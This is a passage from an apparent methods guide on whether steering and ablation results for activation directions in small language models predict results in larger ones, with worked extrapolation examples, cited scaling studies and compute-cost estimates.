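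The effect of steering can differ greatly between model families, even at similar sizes. Wu and colleagues measured an effect of 22.9 in Gemma-2-27B and 4.9 in Qwen3-32B. Among larger models, they measured 4.5 in Llama-3.1-70B and 7.1 in Qwen2.5-72B. Steering clearly worked in all four, but a trend line of effect against model size would mostly reflect which family was tested at each size.

Even within one model family, the trend with size can depend on the behaviour. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025) combined steering with prompts to change the summaries written by Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Sentiment changed in much the same way at all three sizes, while the effects on toxicity and readability grew with size. Better instruction following in the larger models may explain part of that growth, but a flat trend for sentiment still can't replace a test of another behaviour.

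### Predicting a larger model

A researcher with results from several small models may want to extend the trend to 7 billion parameters. Suppose removing a direction eliminates the following shares of a behaviour (the numbers are invented).

| Parameters | 124M | 355M | 774M | 1.5B | 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | 20% | 35% | 45% | 60% | 62% |

A straight line in the logarithm of the parameter count N fits these points well:

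effect ≈ −248 + 33.1 log₁₀ N

The effect rises by about 10 percentage points with every doubling of size. At 7 billion parameters, the line predicts about 78%. The 95% prediction interval is

78 ± t · s · √( 1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² )

where x is log₁₀ N for the new model, xᵢ are the values for the n = 5 tested models and x̄ is their average. The scatter around the line is s = 2.85 points, and t = 3.18 is large because five points leave only three degrees of freedom after fitting a line. The root comes to 1.46, so the interval is 78 ± 13, or about 65% to 91%.

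At 70 billion parameters, the same line predicts 111%, which is impossible. A curve that can't go above 100%, such as a straight line in the log-odds, predicts 77% at 7 billion and 94% at 70 billion. The two fits almost agree at 7 billion, but at larger sizes the prediction depends on which curve the researcher chose.

Both could be wrong even at 7 billion parameters. The effect rises by only two percentage points between 1.5 and 2.7 billion, so it may have levelled off at about 61%. That is below the entire prediction interval, which allows for scatter around the line but assumes that the line continues. The apparent plateau could also come from a change of model family, since the first four sizes match the GPT-2 models and the fifth matches Phi-2.

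The last step of the test is meant to catch such errors. If the researcher records a prediction of 65% to 91% before running the 7-billion-parameter model, a result of 61% is evidence against the line, whereas a curve chosen afterwards can be made to fit almost any result.

Billa's measurements in Pythia show how weak a successful prediction can be. The table gives the rise in the target word's probability, in percentage points, averaged over 23 concepts.

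| Pythia model | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average steering effect | 1.1 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

A line through the first four models predicts 3.6 points at 6.9 billion parameters, with a 95% prediction interval from −4.9 to 12.0. The interval is so wide that the close match to the actual 3.7 is mostly luck. Billa describes the change from the smallest model to the largest as a roughly 3.4-fold increase, but there is no increase from the 410-million-parameter model to the largest.

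An extrapolation can fail towards smaller models too. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, found that steering became weaker with size in Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They fitted

y = 0.081 + 2.4 · e^(−0.42x)

where y is the largest change in the probability of the expected answer and x is the size in billions of parameters. A curve with three adjustable numbers can pass through almost any three points, so a good fit is no evidence for its shape. At 1 billion parameters it predicts a change of 1.66, although a probability can't change by more than 1. The measured decline also needs a check with strength scaled to the activations. Ali and colleagues scaled their vectors by the typical length of the differences between paired prompts, and Wu and colleagues warn that uncalibrated strengths can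 make steering seem to weaken or strengthen with size.

### When small experiments predict large ones

Research on training offers the most general evidence on small-scale experiments, because developers often use small training runs to choose a design for a large one. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) argues that such experiments often seem unreliable because researchers tune them too little. The team trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters to predict the loss of models up to 268 million. They saw no regular relation between size and loss when they tried four settings of the training options (such as the learning rate) at each size, but with 256 settings the relation was clear and accurately predicted the loss of the larger models.

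Small models were harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of random settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The choice of layer and strength may matter in a similar way in experiments on directions, as the contrast between the two rows of Qwen3 results suggests. But larger models aren't always less sensitive to those choices, as the refusal direction in Qwen2.5-72B showed.

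Even with good tuning, extrapolating far beyond the tested sizes was unreliable. Lourie and colleagues fitted curves to several independent samples of training runs, and the curves agreed near the tested sizes but diverged further out. They also compared two places to put a transformer's normalisation layers. One design was better at every size they explored, but the prediction for much larger models depended on whether they let the two designs' curves level off at different losses or forced them to level off at the same loss. They recommend using a few well-separated sizes and keeping the largest to check the prediction.

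Their method predicts the training loss for fixed training data, and that loss falls smoothly as models grow. An ablation's effect is more like a score on a particular task, and task scores change less regularly with model size. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably.

In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, small models worked well as proxies for larger ones. The researchers trained models of different sizes on ten datasets. Datasets that gave a 57-million-parameter model a lower loss generally did the same for a 760-million-parameter model, which used 175 times as much computing power. With 40-million-parameter proxies, the match was weaker on two of six tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA, both of which consist of factual questions.

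This success doesn't necessarily extend to directions. *Small-to-Large Generalization* uses a large model that is itself within the proxy range. It also compares losses, which two models can share even if they work differently inside. It tests only whether datasets rank in the same order, while an ablation study usually needs the size of the effect as well. Some proxies predicted the larger model's losses well even on tasks where their own accuracy was no better than chance. An ablation can't work on those tasks, because the proxy has no behaviour to remove.

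Some regularities extend past 7 billion parameters. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, followed models of 14 million to 12 billion parameters through training. The predictions of all the models first matched the frequencies of single words, then of pairs, and then of longer sequences. Three simple measures explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that a model gave to words: how common a word is, how often it follows the preceding words, and how similar it is in meaning to its context. This is good evidence that models of different sizes learn similar things in a similar order. But like the work on training data, it concerns what models predict, not which directions they use.

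The closest evidence on directions comes from Billa, who used a small model to predict which concepts would be easy to steer in larger ones. The method applies the unembedding to activations in earlier layers and counts how often the correct next word is the top prediction. Scores from Qwen2.5-1.5B had a rank correlation of 0.88 with steering effects in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.85 with those in Llama-3.1-8B.

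Part of this correlation comes from concepts that score near zero and hardly steer. When Billa left out the lowest-scoring concepts and compared scores with effects within each model, the correlation fell from 0.86 to about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B, but stayed above 0.8 in the Qwen and Llama models. All the answers were single words, and the experiments tested adding directions but not removing them. Even so, the result supports using a 1.5-billion-parameter model to decide which concepts to test at 7 billion.

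### When a direct test is cheaper than an argument

For one target of about 7 billion parameters, a researcher can often skip the extrapolation. The weights need only about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so 256 prompts of 50 tokens require

2 × 7 × 10⁹ × 256 × 50 ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁴ operations

A graphics card that performs 5 × 10¹³ operations a second would finish in about four seconds. Generating 100 tokens of response to each prompt would triple the number of operations and more than triple the time, because the model produces tokens one after another. Billa ran every experiment, including those on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, on a single 24-gigabyte card. The main steering analysis took about two hours per model.

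Llama-3.1-8B is cheap enough to run that spending an afternoon testing it directly is more useful than carefully arguing that GPT-2 small should resemble it. Proxies are easier to justify for models far above 7 billion parameters. A 70-billion-parameter model needs ten times the memory of a 7-billion-parameter one, and outsiders can't inspect a model's activations if its developer keeps the weights private. For those models, a 7-billion-parameter model is an affordable proxy and a closer one than GPT-2 small.

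Compressing the weights makes some large models practical to run, but whether it changes the results needs a separate check. Wu and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B at 16 and 8 bits per weight and measured steering effects of 4.9 and 4.3, respectively, with overlapping confidence intervals. This is some evidence that steering results hold at 8 bits, but it doesn't test ablation or the 4-bit weights that many researchers use for 70-billion-parameter models.

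Small models still have an advantage when an experiment needs many runs. Testing every combination of 32 layers, five strengths, ten prompt draws and four kinds of direction would take 6,400 runs, or more than six hours on the 7-billion-parameter model at the speed above. GPT-2 small would finish the same number of runs in about seven minutes, and it has fewer layers to test. A researcher can use the small model to find mistakes in the prompts, choose the controls and drop concepts that don't work, then run a shorter sweep on the target model.

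Small models have a much greater advantage for questions that require training new models. Lourie and colleagues estimate that one run at 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, if the training data grows in proportion to the model. Training a single 7-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens takes about 9 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 50 million times as many as the check with 256 prompts. Few groups could train ten seeds at that size, so small models may be the only ones in which researchers can properly study questions about seeds or the course of training.
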